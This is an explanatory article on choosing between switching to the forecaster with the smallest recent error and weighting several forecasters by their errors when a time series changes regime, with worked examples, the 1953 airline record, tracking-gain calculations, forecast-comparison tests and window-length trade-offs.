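# Switching or averaging between forecasters around a regime change

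## The two rules and the problem they address

Error-based switching and error-weighted averaging are two rules for making one forecast out of several when a time series may change its behaviour. A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, such as a city's hourly gas consumption or an airline's monthly traffic. A forecaster is any model or source that issues a forecast at every step (called an "expert" in machine-learning papers on the subject). People predicting a series often have more than one forecaster, such as two statistical models, or one model fitted to winter data and another to summer data. Error-based switching uses only the forecaster with the smallest recent error. Error-weighted averaging uses all the forecasts and gives more weight to forecasters whose recent errors were smaller.

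### The setting

In each round, every forecaster issues a number, the system makes its own forecast from those numbers, and then the outcome arrives. A loss scores each forecast against the outcome. The absolute error is the size of the miss, and the squared error is the square of that size, so large misses count for much more. If the forecasters are models that learn, each outcome is used first to test them and then to train them. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes this test-then-train order, which ensures that no model is scored on a point it has already learned.

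*A Natural Gas Consumption Forecasting System for Continual Learning Scenarios* (Svoboda, Basterrech and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this type for Prague, built using hourly gas consumption from 2013 to 2020. At midnight, the system forecasts each of the next 24 hours with a separate model, and the models then train on that day's outcomes. A set of models that work together as one forecaster in this way is called a model collection. Gas consumption in Prague depends heavily on household heating, and a model that does well in January may do badly in June, so the researchers also trained separate collections for different parts of the year.

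The passage from one such part to the next is a regime change, meaning a lasting change in how the series behaves, and its date is the change point. Research on data streams calls this "concept drift", which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines as a difference, between two points in time, in the joint probability distribution of the inputs and the outcome. The relation between inputs and outcome may change, as when a new strain of an illness alters what a given set of symptoms implies. Or the relation may hold while the inputs become unlike those the model trained on, as in the paper's example of a weather model that trained on autumn data and then receives winter data. Either kind of change can reverse the ranking of two forecasters, but a regime change that hurts all forecasters equally gives no reason to prefer a different one.

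Regime changes also differ in speed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes abrupt shifts, in which the series moves to its new behaviour in a single step, from gradual shifts, in which the transition takes several steps. Khan and Sadaoui give the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumers as an example of an abrupt shift and the slow wear of machinery as an example of a gradual one. *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (Sun, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) divides the slow shifts into those where points from the old and new regimes alternate for a while and those where the series passes through intermediate states that belong to neither regime. Both kinds count as gradual shifts below.

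To compare forecasters, a system needs a stretch of past steps over which to total or average their losses: the error window. Sun and colleagues write the average over the last *n* steps as

(1/*n*) × [loss at step *t* − *n* + 1 + … + loss at step *t*].

The window can be as short as one step or as long as the whole record. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) includes both, with one set of weights based on only the latest error and another based on all errors to date.

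### Both rules on one example

Suppose forecaster A predicts 10 for the next step and forecaster B predicts 14. On the previous step, A missed by 4 and B missed by 1, and the error window covers only that step.

Switching compares 4 with 1, takes B, and forecasts 14. A's forecast has no influence at all.

Averaging gives each forecaster a weight inversely proportional to its error. B's error was a quarter of A's, so B gets four times the weight, 0.8 against 0.2, and the forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2. Svoboda and colleagues use a slightly different formula, one minus the forecaster's share of the total error, which also gives 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 for A and 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for B. The formulas always agree for two forecasters but can differ for three. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 2 give inverse-error weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the share formula gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 after its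 weights are rescaled to sum to one.

Switching does better here if the outcome is above 13.6, halfway between the two forecasts, and averaging does better if it is below. If the outcome is 15, switching misses by 1 and averaging by 1.8. If it is 11, switching misses by 3 and averaging by 2.2.

The rules differ more sharply when the recent errors are nearly equal. Suppose A had missed by 2.1 and B by 2.0. Switching still forecasts 14, and averaging forecasts 12.05. If the two errors were swapped, a change of only 0.1 in each, switching would forecast 10 and averaging 11.95. A small change in the recent errors can therefore move the switching forecast by the full distance between A and B.

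A simpler alternative is to switch by date, replacing one forecaster with the next at the change point regardless of their recent errors. Svoboda and colleagues also tried this, locating the change points in the 2013 data and reusing the same calendar dates in every later year. Because the heating season does not end on the same day each spring, they also tested a boundary of seven days on either side of each date. Within this boundary, both collections run, and one of the two rules is used to decide between them based on recent errors.

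### Why the evidence is late and noisy

Neither rule can react to a regime change until the change has made at least one forecast worse. If the best forecaster changes at step *t*, the system has already issued its forecast for step *t* on the old evidence, so the error at that step is the first sign of the change and the next forecast is the first that can benefit. The wait is often longer. The Prague system issues all 24 of a day's forecasts at midnight, so a shift early in the morning affects the rest of that day's forecasts. In general, the loss of a forecast made *H* periods ahead is known only *H* periods later. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) builds this delay into its weighting scheme.

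The second difficulty is chance, because the worse of two forecasters often has the smaller error on a single step. Suppose forecasters A and B have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero, and B's standard deviation is 1.5 times A's. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows the Cauchy distribution, which puts a probability of (2/π) × arctan(*c*) between −*c* and *c*. A therefore has the smaller absolute error on a given step with probability (2/π) × arctan(1.5), or about 0.63, and B has it on the other 37 per cent of steps. If B's standard deviation is only 20 per cent larger than A's, B has the smaller error on 44 per cent of steps. A switching rule with a one-step window would pick the worse forecaster at these rates even with no regime change.

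A 1953 record of airline traffic shows both difficulties. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger used it in 1969 to argue for combining forecasts, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints it. The record lists the monthly errors of two forecasts of passenger miles flown. One came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and weights recent ones most heavily. The other came from a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. Because the weights sum to one, the error of an averaged forecast is the same weighted average of the two errors, so the table is enough to run both rules. The last two columns give the results from February on, using only the previous month's absolute errors.

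| Month | Exponential smoothing | Box–Jenkins | Switching | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | – | – |
| February | 6 | −10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 18 | 20.3 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 18 | 19.7 |
| May | 3 | −9 | 3 | −2.4 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −17 | −18.3 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −24 | −9.2 |
| August | −16 | 2 | 2 | −3.3 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11 | −11.1 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −10 | −9.5 |
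| November | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12.0 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −7 | −10.0 |
| Mean squared error, February–December | 214 | 204 | 180 | 154 |

Exponential smoothing had the smaller error in each of the first six months, and Box–Jenkins in the next three. Someone who knew the whole year in advance could have used exponential smoothing through June and Box–Jenkins from July, for a mean squared error of 136. The switching rule's error was 180, and the whole difference comes from July. Exponential smoothing had the smaller error in June, so the rule used it again in July and missed by 24, while Box–Jenkins missed by 10.

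The autumn rows show how noise affects the switching rule. In October the two forecasts differ by only one unit, but that is enough to return the rule to exponential smoothing for November. The November errors tie, and the formula of Svoboda and colleagues resolves ties in favor of the second forecaster, here Box–Jenkins, which happened to do better in December. If the rule had chosen exponential smoothing instead, the mean squared error of switching would have been 191.

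Averaging gave 56 per cent of the weight to exponential smoothing in July, so it was no quicker to respond to the change. It missed by only 9.2 because the two forecasters' errors had opposite signs and partly cancelled. July alone puts averaging ahead of switching. Without that month, switching has the lower mean squared error, 140 against 161. Eleven forecasts are far too few to rank the rules, and an equal-weight average, which ignores past errors, scores 164 over the same months, not far behind the weighted one.

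A longer error window evens out the luck of single months, but it also keeps errors from the old regime in the comparison for longer. However, *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of work, cites the economist Allan Timmermann's conclusion that weights based on short or discounted records are more variable and do quite poorly when the series is stable.

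### Where the rules come from

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces the idea of combining estimates to Laplace in 1818, but credits D. J. Reid (1968 and 1969) and Bates and Granger (1969) with founding the field. Bates and Granger objected to the usual practice of picking the better forecast and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information, because it draws on different variables or assumes a different relation between them (reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* in a 2001 volume of Granger's essays). They set the weights from past errors. One of their procedures, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes it, starts both forecasts at a weight of 0.5, since there are no errors to compare at the first step. Wang and colleagues list five procedures. Three use only the size of each forecaster's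 squared errors, and the other two also estimate how the errors move together. Some use a window of recent steps, and others keep the whole record but discount older errors.

Those weights adapt, but they don't represent regimes. Deutsch, Granger and Teräsvirta (1994), in *The combination of forecasts using changing weights*, include regimes in the model. One version of their method switches abruptly between separate sets of weights for each regime, while the smooth-transition version moves gradually from one set to the other. The forecaster may not know which regime is in force, so the method has to estimate that as well. In two empirical examples, the changing weights gave smaller squared errors on new data than a fixed linear combination did, in some cases much smaller. Two examples are limited evidence, but they show that changing the weights can improve forecasts.

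Machine-learning researchers approached the problem without a statistical model of the series. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, divide the sequence into segments, allow a different expert to be best in each, and compare their new algorithm, fixed share, with the best such division in hindsight. Fixed share keeps some weight on every expert so that one that has fallen behind can recover. With *n* experts, a sequence of length ℓ and *k* switches, they prove that the extra loss grows no faster than *k* log *n* + *k* log(ℓ/*k*). The first term can be read as the loss from having to find out which expert is best after each switch, and the second as the loss from not knowing when the switches come. The guarantee is relative to the best division into segments, so its practical value depends on how much that division improves on the single best forecaster.

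## Check whether the best forecaster changes often enough to matter

Switching adds error even when the series is stable, because chance often puts the worse forecaster ahead for a while. Before building either rule, a practitioner should therefore use the forecasters' past losses to estimate the possible gain. If one forecaster was best nearly all the time, or if the lead changed too quickly to follow, error-based switching is unlikely to improve accuracy enough to offset its mistakes.

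Regime changes in the series or in a model's fitted parameters may not show whether the best forecaster has changed. Rossi, in a survey of forecasting in unstable environments, concludes that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2007) gives an example with two simplified models of an economy. One wrongly sets a quantity to 0, the other wrongly sets it to 1, and the model with the value nearer the truth does better. All the economy's parameters can change while that quantity stays the same, in which case the ranking of the models stays the same too.

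### The tracking gain

Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, uses a measure called the tracking gain. It is the loss per step that the best sequence of forecasters with at most *m* switches saves over the best single forecaster, when someone picks both in hindsight. For a record of *T* steps,

*g*(*m*) = (1/*T*) × [total loss of the best single forecaster − total loss of the best sequence with at most *m* switches].

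Trying every sequence is hopeless, since two forecasters and 100 steps already allow 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A dynamic program finds the best one by working through the record once and keeping only the smallest totals so far. Let *V*(*t*, *i*, *j*) be the smallest total loss over the first *t* steps among sequences that use forecaster *i* at step *t* and have switched at most *j* times. Such a sequence either used *i* at the previous step too, or has just switched to *i* from some other forecaster *k*. Therefore

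*V*(*t*, *i*, *j*) = loss of *i* at step *t* + the smaller of *V*(*t* − 1, *i*, *j*) and the lowest *V*(*t* − 1, *k*, *j* − 1) over all *k* other than *i*.

At step 1, *V* is the forecaster's loss, and when *j* = 0 the only option is to stay with the same forecaster. The lowest *V*(*T*, *i*, *m*) over all *i* is the total loss of the best sequence. With eight forecasters, three switches and 50,000 steps, the program makes 1.6 million updates, which takes seconds on a laptop.

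The table runs the program on two forecasters and eight steps. The losses are absolute errors, and the last four columns are running totals.

| Step | Loss of A | Loss of B | No switch, now on A | No switch, now on B | At most one switch, now on A | At most one switch, now on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
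| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 13 |

B is the best single forecaster, with a total of 19 against 22 for A. One switch lowers the total to 13, so *g*(1) = (19 − 13)/8 = 0.75. The last column, read upwards from 13, shows where the switch happened. The totals 13, 11, 8 and 7 come from staying on B, but the 5 at step 4 is B's loss of 1 plus A's total of 4 at step 3. The best sequence therefore uses A for the first three steps and B for the last five.

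A second switch does not help, so *g*(2) is also 0.75. With a third, we can switch back to A for step 7, where A missed by 2 and B by 3, and then return to B. This lowers the total loss to 12 and raises the gain to 0.875. More switches cannot lower the total further, because 12 is already the sum of the smaller loss at every step.

The tracking gain *g*(*m*) is an upper limit on what a real-time rule with at most *m* switches can save on the same record, because the program's search includes the rule's sequence of choices. A sensible *m* is the number of regime changes the record could plausibly contain. For example, a heating season that starts and ends once a year gives 16 in eight years.

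### The gain on real data

Balsubramani computed the gain for one artificial stream and four real ones, with all losses scaled to between 0 and 1. The artificial stream has 2,000 steps in four segments of 500. In each segment, one of the eight forecasters leads with an average loss of 0.15, while the others average between 0.45 and 0.75. The tracking gain is 0.284. This is within the range expected from this design, because a forecaster that leads only one segment loses 0.30 to 0.60 more than the leader on the other three-quarters of the steps, or 0.225 to 0.45 more per step overall.

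The real streams are household electricity demand, regional electricity demand, the load on electricity transformers and a panel of shares. The eight forecasters are standard ones, such as repeating the last value, repeating the value from a day or a week earlier, rolling averages, the typical value for the time of day, and extrapolating the recent drift. On these streams the gain was between 0.0005 and 0.0014, at least 200 times smaller than on the artificial stream. When Balsubramani cut each real stream into four equal parts, the same forecaster was best in all four. No weighting algorithm beat the best single forecaster on any of the real streams. The algorithms tested included fixed share with a sharing rate of 0.02, which redistributed 2 per cent of the weight among the forecasters at each step.

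These gains are small compared with the loss that tracking can add. With its constants set to one, Herbster and Warmuth's bound for fixed share allows an extra loss of 3 ln 8 + 3 ln(ℓ/3) over ℓ steps for three switches among eight forecasters. A gain of 0.284 per step offsets this after about 50 steps. A gain of 0.0014 takes about 24,000 steps, and a gain of 0.0005 takes about 73,000, or more than eight years of hourly data. The bound describes a worst case, so these step counts are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

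The best forecaster did change on the real streams, but the changes didn't last. With no limit on switches, the gain rose to between 0.09 and 0.23, but this took 5,000 to 27,000 switches. Counting how often the leader changed would also have been misleading. The forecaster with the lowest recent loss changed 432 times per thousand steps on the share data and only 15 times on regional demand, yet the tracking gains were similar and no algorithm won on either. Balsubramani also tried eight specialists that each covered one part of the day and so rotated by design, but the best single forecaster still won.

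Four streams, three of them from electricity, are a narrow sample, and the eight standard forecasters are general-purpose rules. A system with seasonal specialists, like the one in Prague, may have a much larger gain, so its operators would need to compute it themselves.

A large potential gain does not guarantee a large reduction in loss either. On the artificial stream, the potential gain was 0.284 per step, or 568 units of loss over 2,000 steps. The best of Balsubramani's own weighting schedules, which have no special mechanism for following a change in which forecaster is best, beat the best single forecaster by 16.7 units, about 3 per cent of the potential gain.

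### Switches that are only noise

Picking the better forecaster at each step after seeing the outcomes makes switching look useful even when there are no regimes. Suppose two forecasters are always equally good, and their errors *x* and *y* are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Each has a mean absolute error of 0.80, so |*x*| and |*y*| sum to 1.60 on average. The larger of the two equals (|*x* + *y*| + |*x* − *y*|)/2, which averages 1.13, so the smaller averages 1.60 − 1.13 = 0.47. Picking the smaller error every time therefore appears to reduce the loss by 0.33 per step, or over 40 per cent.

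Limiting the number of switches reduces this illusory gain but does not eliminate it. With one switch allowed, the apparent gain per step in pure noise falls only as the inverse square root of the record's length, so halving the gain requires four times as much data.

One way to check whether the gain could be luck is to shuffle the steps, keeping each step's losses together, and compute the gain again. Shuffling leaves every forecaster's total unchanged but breaks up any regimes. In the eight-step example, only orderings that put all three of A's clear wins near one end of the record can match the original gain of 0.75. The orderings that match it make up 94 in every 1,120, or 8.4 per cent. Luck alone would therefore produce a gain this large about one time in twelve, even though the change from A to B looks obvious in the table.

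Shuffling assumes that the losses at neighbouring steps are unrelated. If large errors come in clusters, shuffling breaks up the clusters and makes the real record look more unusual than it is. Shuffling whole blocks of steps reduces the problem, and econometricians have formal tests that allow for this dependence.

### Tests for a temporary advantage

The usual test for comparing two forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test, uses their average loss difference over the whole sample, so an advantage that reverses halfway can cancel out. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed following the difference through time. Their fluctuation test works as follows:

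1. Subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's at every step.
2. Add up the differences over a moving window of fixed length *w*.
3. Divide each sum by √*w* and by an estimate of the differences' standard deviation that allows for correlation between steps.
4. Plot the result against a pair of boundary lines. If the forecasters are equally good at every date, the whole path stays between the lines with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

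In the 2007 version of their paper, Giacomini and Rossi constructed two cases where one model forecasts better early and the other forecasts better later. Averaged over the full sample, the models looked equally good in one case, and the early winner looked better in the other. The moving window showed the reversal in both cases.

In the eight-step example, with a four-step window and a standard deviation of 2.2 (ignoring correlation), the statistic rises from −1.1 to 1.8. Both values are within ±1.96, the usual limits for a single window chosen in advance, and the limits for a search over several windows are wider. Eight steps are also too few for the test's large-sample theory to apply. An R function by Krueger runs the test on two series of losses, with a window of 10 to 90 per cent of the sample.

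A path that crosses only one boundary shows that the forecasters were not equally good throughout, but one of them may have been better the whole time. A path that crosses the upper boundary at one time and the lower boundary at another is evidence for switching. Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test looks for a single date at which the ranking changes. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, instead apply standard tests for a change in the mean to the loss differences. Changes in volatility, such as those after the 2008 financial crisis, can distort all these comparisons, and *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* offers a version of the fluctuation test that is robust to them.

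The fluctuation test requires choosing a window length in advance. To decide which forecasts of UK inflation were worth combining, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, developed a scan test that searches over both when a forecast's advantage starts and how long it lasts. Their null hypothesis is that a candidate forecast is not expected to beat the benchmark in any month or at any forecast horizon.

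They had 215 months of forecasts at horizons of 1 to 24 months, and they considered every interval of 6 to 12 consecutive months. That makes 1,449 intervals and 34,776 combinations of interval and horizon. Testing each one separately at the 5 per cent level could produce over 1,700 false alarms. The researchers instead compute one statistic for each combination and keep only the largest:

(sum of the loss differences in the interval) / (*L*^0.4 × *Q*^0.1),

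where *L* is the number of months and *Q* is the sum of squared deviations from the interval's mean difference. Ordinary standardization would divide by *Q*^0.5 alone. But *Q* is itself very noisy when it comes from six months of data, and in simulations the larger exponents rejected the null far too often.

The researchers then use a bootstrap to estimate how large the maximum gets by chance. They subtract each interval's mean from its loss differences, multiply the results by random normal numbers, and recompute the largest of the 34,776 statistics. They do this 4,999 times, and the p-value is essentially the share of these maxima that exceed the real one. If the loss differences are correlated from month to month, they use random multipliers that are correlated too.

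In simulations based on the inflation data, existing tests rejected the null hypothesis too often on intervals this short, but the scan test did not. The scan test's theory requires the expected advantage to change little within an interval compared with the noise, which may not hold if the advantage reverses abruptly mid-interval.

Because the null hypothesis is one-sided, a rejection shows which forecast was better. Chen and colleagues note that the test can reject in both directions when the better forecast becomes the worse one. To justify switching, a practitioner needs both rejections at the same horizon. If a forecast is better one month ahead but worse a year ahead, the practitioner only needs to make a fixed choice for each horizon.

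### Whether recent winners keep winning

Even a real advantage is useless if it ends before you can detect it from the errors. A quick check is to count how often the winner at one step also wins the next. In the eight-step example, this happened four times out of seven. A and B won four steps each, so a random ordering of their wins would give three repeats on average. Four repeats is therefore little evidence of persistence.

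In *How to Predict Your Next Forecasting Model*, Granziera and Sekhposyan (2017) studied persistence on a larger scale, forecasting US industrial production and inflation with 117 models. Each model adds one economic variable to a benchmark that uses only the series' own past. Averaged over 1970 to 2016, few models differed significantly in accuracy from the benchmark. They then regressed the differences in forecast loss on information available at the time of the forecast, such as the state of the business cycle, financial stress or the models' latest relative performance. For forecasts a year ahead, past relative performance was the most useful predictor of later relative performance, more clearly for inflation than for industrial production. For forecasts a month ahead, financial conditions were more useful.

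They also used these regressions to build rules that either choose between a model and the benchmark or average the two, and tested the rules over 465 months. The rules reduced the root mean squared error by up to 12 per cent, with larger gains at the one-year horizon. Averaging beat the benchmark for slightly more models than selection did, and the gains were similar in size. The 12 per cent is the best result from over a hundred models and some twenty predictors, and the charts leave out every case in which a rule did worse than the benchmark.

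In a later version, *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018) also report gains over common combination schemes. They cite Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann (2006), who used the persistence of past forecast errors to set averaging weights. This evidence comes from monthly economic data, and a faster series, such as share prices, may behave differently.

### When averaging helps without a tracking gain

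A small tracking gain rules out switching, but averaging may still help. The dynamic program picks one forecaster at each step without considering averages of their forecasts. Suppose forecaster A is always 2 too high and forecaster B is always 2 too low. Their losses are equal at every step, so the tracking gain is zero for any *m*, but their equal-weight average is always right. The four-stream comparison could not have detected this benefit because Balsubramani scored each algorithm by the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, which would be 2 here.

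In another experiment in the same paper, four small language models assigned probabilities to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in 50,000 tokens of text. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. The largest model had the lowest average loss, 3.15, and a weighting algorithm scored by the average of the models' losses only matched it. An equal mixture of the four models' probabilities had a loss of 2.47.

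The airline record from 1953 has both kinds of gain. Allowing one switch gives a tracking gain of 68 in mean squared error, and the equal-weight average achieved more than half of that gain without switching.

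## Measure recent error: which loss, how long a window, what delay

If past losses suggest that switching could help, the practitioner must next choose how to measure recent error, since both rules depend on it.

### Absolute or squared loss

The loss should reflect the harm a forecast error does. Absolute error suits cases where the harm grows in proportion to the error, and squared error suits cases where it grows faster. The rules work with either, and Svoboda and colleagues don't specify an error measure in their formulas.

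With only one error per forecaster, absolute and squared error lead to the same switching decision, because the forecaster with the smaller absolute error also has the smaller squared error. The averaging weights do depend on the loss. In the earlier example, where A missed by 4 and B by 1, inverse absolute errors gave weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Inverse squared errors give about 0.06 and 0.94, which moves the forecast from 13.2 to 13.8.

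Absolute error and squared error can rank forecasters differently over several steps. A forecaster that misses by 3 twice has a total absolute error of 6, which is worse than the 5 of a forecaster that misses by 0 and then by 5. But its total squared error is 18, which is better than the other forecaster's 25.

*Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) also covers losses that ignore the size of the error. One counts wins, the steps on which a weighted combination is closer to the outcome than the equal-weight average. Two forecasters can be compared the same way, by counting how often each was closer.

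### The chance of picking the wrong forecaster

Suppose a regime change has just made a new forecaster the better one. Its forecasts are exact except for noise in the outcome, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The old forecaster's forecasts are now too high by δ. If the noise on some step is ε, the new forecaster misses by ε and the old one by ε − δ. The old forecaster's squared error exceeds the new one's by

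(ε − δ)² − ε² = δ² − 2δε.

Over a window of *m* steps, the average difference is δ² − 2δ × (the average noise). The old forecaster looks better when this is negative, which happens when the average noise exceeds δ/2. The average of *m* independent noise terms is normal with standard deviation σ/√*m*, so

chance of picking the wrong forecaster = Φ(−δ√*m* / (2σ)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If δ equals σ, the chance is about 31 per cent for a window of one step, 9 per cent for 7 steps and 3 per cent for 14. If the bias is half as large, the same reliability takes four times as many steps.

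Svoboda and colleagues use a one-step window, but they measure error across a whole collection of models, so that step can include 24 hourly errors. An unexpectedly warm day pushes many of those errors in the same direction, so they provide less information than 24 independent errors would.

A practitioner rarely knows δ and σ, but can estimate the chance of a wrong pick from past losses. The difference in squared error has mean δ² and standard deviation 2δσ, so the chance of a wrong pick is also Φ(−√*m* × mean / standard deviation). This formula also works approximately for other losses, and for forecasters that differ in more than bias, if the window is long enough for the average loss difference to be close to normal.

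For absolute error with δ = σ, the mean difference is 0.37σ and the standard deviation is 0.80σ. Over a 14-step window, absolute error then picks the wrong forecaster about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for squared error. It would need about 17 per cent more steps to be as reliable as squared error. Counting wins loses more information. Over 7 steps, it picks the wrong forecaster 14 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for squared error.

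Absolute error does much better when the noise contains outliers. If the outcome jumps by 10σ for one step, the squared-error difference on that step is −19σ², which cancels the average advantage of 19 ordinary steps. The absolute-error difference cannot exceed δ in magnitude, so the same outlier cancels the average advantage of fewer than three ordinary steps.

These figures all assume that the noise is independent from step to step. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the chance of a wrong pick at 14 steps rises from 3 to 13 per cent. Such correlation is common. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* found that a standard linear model's errors were correlated over time on all five benchmark series it tested.

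### What a longer window costs after a change

Suppose forecaster A is exact before the change and biased by δ after it, while B is biased by δ before and exact after. Once *k* steps of the new regime have passed, the window holds *k* steps where B's loss is lower and *m* − *k* where A's is lower, each by δ² on average. B's total loss over the window is therefore lower on average only when *k* exceeds *m*/2. Until then, switching usually stays with A, whose loss at each step is about δ² higher than B's.

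When δ = σ, lengthening the window from 7 to 14 steps reduces the chance of a wrong pick in a settled regime from 9.3 to 3.1 per cent, which lowers the average loss by about 0.062δ² per step. But after each regime change, the pick reverses 3.5 steps later than with the 7-step window, which adds 3.5δ² to the loss. The longer window is better only if regimes last more than about 3.5/0.062 ≈ 56 steps.

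The table extends the comparison to other windows, with a change every 100 or every 1,000 steps. Its counts include wrong picks made while the window contains both old and new losses. The chances of a wrong pick with *k* and with *m* − *k* new losses sum to one, so the expected number of wrong picks in a regime of *T* steps is (*m* + 1)/2 + (*T* − *m* − 1) × Φ(−δ√*m*/(2σ)).

| Window (steps) | Wrong picks in a settled regime | Average steps until the ranking reverses | Wrong picks overall, change every 100 steps | Wrong picks overall, change every 1,000 steps |
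|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.5 | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| 7 | 9.3% | 3.5 | 12.6% | 9.6% |
| 14 | 3.1% | 7 | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 14 | 14.8% | 1.8% |
| 56 | 0.01% | 28 | 28.5% | 2.9% |

The best window only about doubles, from 13 steps to 29, when regimes last 1,000 steps instead of 100. Picking the wrong forecaster adds δ² on average, whereas weighting the two forecasts equally would add δ²/4 at every step.

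### The best window for a hidden regime

*Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (Pambukyan and Nersisyan, November 2026) solves a closely related problem. A series switches at random between hidden regimes, and each observation is the current regime's mean plus noise. The method averages the last *m* observations and guesses the regime whose mean is nearest. If there are two regimes and two forecasters, each always predicting a different regime's mean, this is the same as error-based switching with a rolling window. The forecaster with the lower squared error over the window is the one whose prediction is nearest to the window's average.

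The main result is that when a change falls inside the window, the guess is wrong exactly half the time, averaged over all positions of the change and both directions, whatever the distribution of the noise. Each window with *k* observations from the new regime and *m* − *k* from the old one has a mirror image, in which the same observations occur but the series has moved in the opposite direction. Both windows have the same average and so lead to the same guess, but the correct answers are opposite, so exactly one guess is wrong.

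If *s* is the probability of a change at each step, the share of wrong guesses is at most

(error in a settled regime) + *s*(*m* − 1)/2.

With normal noise, the first term is the wrong-pick formula above, with δ as the gap between the regime means. The bound holds for any stationary pattern of changes, as long as observations from one regime tend to be larger than those from the other. When the chance of a change doesn't depend on how long the regime has lasted (Markov switching), the bound is nearly exact at the best window.

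Minimizing the bound gives a formula for the window. Let κ = *s*σ²/δ², roughly the number of changes expected in the time it takes to tell the regimes apart. If *z* solves φ(*z*)/*z* = 4κ, where φ is the normal density, the best window is about 4*z*²σ²/δ². With δ = σ and a 1 per cent chance of change per step, κ is 0.01, *z* is about 1.84 and the window is about 13.5. The exact optimum is 14. An older type of bound, which counts every window containing a change as an error, gives 22.

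Poor estimates of κ raise the formula's error only modestly. When κ was at most 0.03, using half its true value raised the error by at most 10 per cent, and using double raised it by at most 24 per cent. It is therefore safer to underestimate how often regimes change, and so use a longer window.

Pambukyan and Nersisyan compare the best window with the Bayes filter, which updates the probability of each regime after every observation. The filter is optimal, but it requires the probabilities of each change and the full distribution of the noise. For κ between 0.001 and 0.03, the best rolling window made 1.15 to 1.38 times as many errors as the filter. The ratio rises slowly toward 2 as changes become rarer.

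The window has the advantage of needing no model of how long regimes last. In simulations with an average regime length of 100 steps, a 14-step window was wrong 8.7 per cent of the time under Markov switching, 9.2 per cent when the lengths were more regular and 7.3 per cent when they were a mix of short and long. The filter was still better by a factor of 1.18 to 1.28, even though its model of regime lengths was wrong in the last two cases.

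Choosing a forecaster for the next step is slightly harder than identifying the current regime, because the regime may change before the next outcome. If the chance of a change is 1 per cent, an 8.7 per cent error rate in identifying the regime becomes a 9.5 per cent error rate in choosing the forecaster.

With three regimes, a rolling window falls further behind. Suppose the regimes are winter, spring and summer, with evenly spaced means. If the series jumps straight from winter to summer, the window's average passes through the spring range, and the expected delay in identifying the new regime is three-quarters of the window's length instead of half. At κ = 0.001, the window made 1.37 times as many errors as the filter when the series moved only between neighbouring regimes, and 1.87 times as many when a third of the changes skipped the middle regime.

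These results assume known regime means and independent noise. A forecaster whose bias varies within a regime would need its own simulation, but the trade-off between noise and delay would still apply.

### Discounting old errors

A rolling window weights every loss inside it equally and ignores older ones. Exponential discounting multiplies the running total by a factor β between 0 and 1 at each step, then adds the latest loss, so a loss that is *j* steps old has weight β^*j*.

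When losses are independent, an average discounted by a factor β per step is as noisy as a rolling average over (1 + β)/(1 − β) steps, so β = 13/15, or about 0.87, matches a 14-step window. The discounted average reacts faster to a change because it gives recent losses more weight. The new losses hold 1 − β^k of the total weight k steps after the change, so they reach half after 4.8 steps, compared with 7 for the rolling window.

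The disadvantage of discounting is that the old losses never disappear entirely. Fourteen steps after the change, the rolling window contains only new losses, while the discounted total still has 13 per cent of its weight on the old regime. With δ = σ, the chance of picking the wrong forecaster is 3 per cent using the window and 9 per cent using the discounted total.

Discounting performed best overall in Pambukyan and Nersisyan's simulations. With the best discount factor, its error was 1.03 to 1.11 times that of the Bayes filter, and the ratio is at most about 1.39 in the limit of rare changes.

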